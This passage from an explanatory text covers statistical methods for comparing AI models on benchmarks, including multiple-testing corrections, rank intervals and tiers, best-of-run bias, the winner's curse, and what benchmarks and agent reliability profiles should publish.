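Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 tests. At a 5 percent threshold, about two would appear significant by chance even if all ten models were equally good, as with the 44 tests in *CaliBench*. Benchmarks that also compare prompts or settings involve many more tests. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do, has 270 McNemar tests across ten models. At the same threshold, these could produce about 13 false findings even if no condition had any effect.

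The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 45 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0011 to be significant. *Holm's method* gives the same protection against even one false finding but yields significant results more often. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. For p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, the Bonferroni threshold is always 0.0167, so only the first is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

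The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient because it limits the expected share of accepted findings that are false, rather than the chance of accepting any false finding. This may suit a developer looking for promising changes to test further, but declaring a winner on a leaderboard requires stricter protection.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* compared five models on the same 100 questions about orthodontics. It first used Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test, to check whether the models differed at all. Where relevant, it then compared pairs of models using McNemar tests with Holm's correction.

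For the 40 comparisons on the older leaderboard, Kotawala found that Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the number of questions needed and raised the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14. These effects are smaller if the benchmark decides beforehand to test only neighbouring ranks, which means 9 tests for ten models instead of 45. Pooling the same prompts across models to enlarge the sample would count each scenario once per model and make the p-value too small, as *SudoBench* points out.

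### Rank intervals and tiers

A list of 45 test results is easier to read when converted into a range of plausible ranks for each model. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) finds each range by counting the models that are significantly better or worse. If rank 1 is the best, a model's highest plausible rank is one more than the number of significantly better models, and its lowest is the total number of models minus the number of significantly worse ones. In a field of six, a model with one significantly better rival and two significantly worse ones has a rank interval of 2 to 4. Holm's method corrects the tests behind each interval for multiple comparisons.

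A simpler approach is to resample the prompts many times with the bootstrap, rank the models each time and report the range of ranks. This works badly when models are tied. If three models share first place, the correct rank of each is the whole range from 1 to 3, but the resamples tend to repeat the order chance produced in the original data. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the full correct range only 66 percent of the time when there were ties, while intervals based on paired tests did so 98 percent of the time.

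Each of these intervals applies to one task. A compliance benchmark may cover many rules but omit one that a user cares about. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore combine the intervals from individual tasks to predict a model's rank on a new one. With 19 rules, for example, one could form a new interval from the second-lowest of the model's 19 lower ends to the second-highest of its 19 upper ends. If each of the 19 intervals has 95 percent coverage, the new interval covers the model's rank on a new rule at least 75 percent of the time, provided that the new rule comes from the same population as the others.

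Rank intervals can be used to form tiers, which are groups of models that the benchmark can't put in order. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) start with the top model and add the next ones in order as long as all the rank intervals in the group share at least one rank. The first model that breaks this overlap starts a new tier. To handle near-ties better, they draw fewer tasks for each bootstrap resample than the benchmark contains, for example 268 instead of 500. Smaller resamples are noisier, so close models change places more often.

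On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, this method put 13 of 173 entries in the top tier. The two entries tied for the lead at 79.2 percent came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the resamples, and the third-placed entry, at 78.8 percent, came first in 26.4 percent. On τ²-bench, five of the seven models tested were in the top tier for the 50 airline tasks and five for the 114 retail tasks, but one model was clearly ahead on the telecom tasks.

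Models in the same tier are not necessarily equally good, and the size of a tier depends on how wide the rank intervals are. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries with 80 percent intervals, 24 with 95 percent intervals and 29 with 99 percent intervals. Benchmark maintainers should therefore choose the interval level before they see the results.

Xu and colleagues treat the models' recorded outputs and the judges' verdicts as fixed, and say that new runs would need a separate assessment. But when each task has one independent run, resampling the tasks already captures random variation in individual runs, though not a shift that affects all the runs together.

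### The bias from picking the best

Reporting only the best of several runs favours inconsistent models, and the gain in score grows with the number of runs. If a model's score varies between runs with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is about 1.16σ for the best of five runs, 1.54σ for the best of ten and 1.87σ for the best of twenty. Model C, with a σ of 3 points on 100 prompts, gains about 3.5 points from five runs.

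Reporting the best of several runs can change a ranking. With one run each on the same prompts, C leads the better model, D, about 12 percent of the time. If C's developer reports the best of five runs and D's developer reports a single run, C leads about a third of the time. The remedy is to report the average of all the runs, including the disappointing ones. Someone who has already picked a run can discard its score and run the model again with new seeds.

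The top of a leaderboard has the same bias even if every developer reports honestly. The model in first place is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true rate. This effect is called the *winner's curse*, and Xu and colleagues estimate its size from the same resamples. They take the top model in each resample, measure how much its score in that resample exceeds its score on the full benchmark, and scale the average excess to the size of the full benchmark.

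For the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the estimate is 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the leader's score falls from 69.0 to 65.9 percent after correction. The largest correction among the 14 benchmarks studied, 3.9 points, was also on a set of only 50 tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The average overstatement was 2.4 points before correction and 0.7 after. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many.

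### Is repetition worth the cost?

Running every prompt five times takes five times as much compute, which is a serious drawback for video models and long agent tasks. But the paired tests, rank intervals and tiers recommended above need only one run per prompt, as long as the benchmark has kept the result for each prompt. For models C and D, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed per model from 1,560 to 560.

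New prompts may also be a better use of the money than repeated runs. With a fixed total of T runs per model, M equals T/K, and the variance of the gap becomes

Var(gap) = (K × V + S) / T.

Raising K never reduces this variance, so if new prompts are free, one run per prompt is the best way to compare averages. For C and D, V is 0, so the choice makes no difference, and 560 prompts with one run each are as precise as 112 prompts with five. The advice to add prompts is consistent with Wang's advice to average over runs, because V is usually small compared with S. Repeated runs on a fixed benchmark are then nearly as useful as new prompts, and they don't require writing any. When new prompts cost money, the allocation formula from the previous section gives the best number of runs, with V and S in place of the variances of a single model.

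The argument applies only to comparisons of averages, not to rankings by pass^k. Evaluators with a tight budget could run every prompt once and repeat a random subset for every model. They could then estimate the sampling variance from disagreements between repeats, at a fraction of the cost of repeating every prompt. Models 30 points apart can be ranked without more runs, so any further money is best spent on pairs with close scores, under a stopping rule chosen in advance.

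### What a benchmark should publish

Readers need more than average scores to check a ranking. The most useful addition is the result of every run on every prompt, which Wang also recommends publishing, because others can then run paired tests that the benchmark's developers left out.

| What to publish | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The result of each run on each prompt | Paired tests, pass@k, pass^k and clustered errors |
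| Seeds, settings, model versions and dates | Reproduction where possible, and separation of chance from a changed model |
| The number of runs per prompt, including failed and discarded runs | A check that nobody picked the best run |
| The judge's two error rates, if possible for each model | Correction of the scores |
| Intervals for gaps and ranks | A judgement about which differences are real |
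| The main summary, chosen before the runs | Protection against choosing whichever measure favours a model |

The last item matters because a model's rank can depend on which summary is used, as GPT-6 Astra's did in Thinkingbox-Bench. A developer who chooses a summary after seeing several can pick the one that favors their model.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for banks that includes much of the same information but serves a different purpose. It describes one deployed agent, including its model, tools, permissions and safeguards, and states what the agent may do and under what conditions it is reliable. Evaluators run the agent repeatedly, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly, and record the software, data and random settings. They keep measures such as task success and rule compliance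 separate instead of combining them into one score.

The proposal also requires evaluators to set minimum results, called floors, before the runs. An agent that fails a safety floor can't receive a profile, however good its average. This is stricter than most leaderboards, where strong results on easy prompts can make up for violations on others. A profile also lists the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model or wider permissions, whereas benchmark scores often stay online after the hosted model has changed.

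The proposal requires less statistical information. Its list of minimum contents doesn't include intervals, the number of runs per scenario or the judge's error rates, although the test plan sets the number of runs and the supporting files include a record of the runs. Without an interval, a floor is as vulnerable to chance as a ranking. If the floor is 95 percent and the evaluators make 20 runs, an agent that complies in 90 percent of runs on average has a 39 percent chance of passing.

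Most profiles can't support a ranking, because each institution tests its agent in its own environment. Hsu and colleagues allow comparative grades only when an independent assessor has tested the agents in a shared environment, using the same scoring method and a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time.
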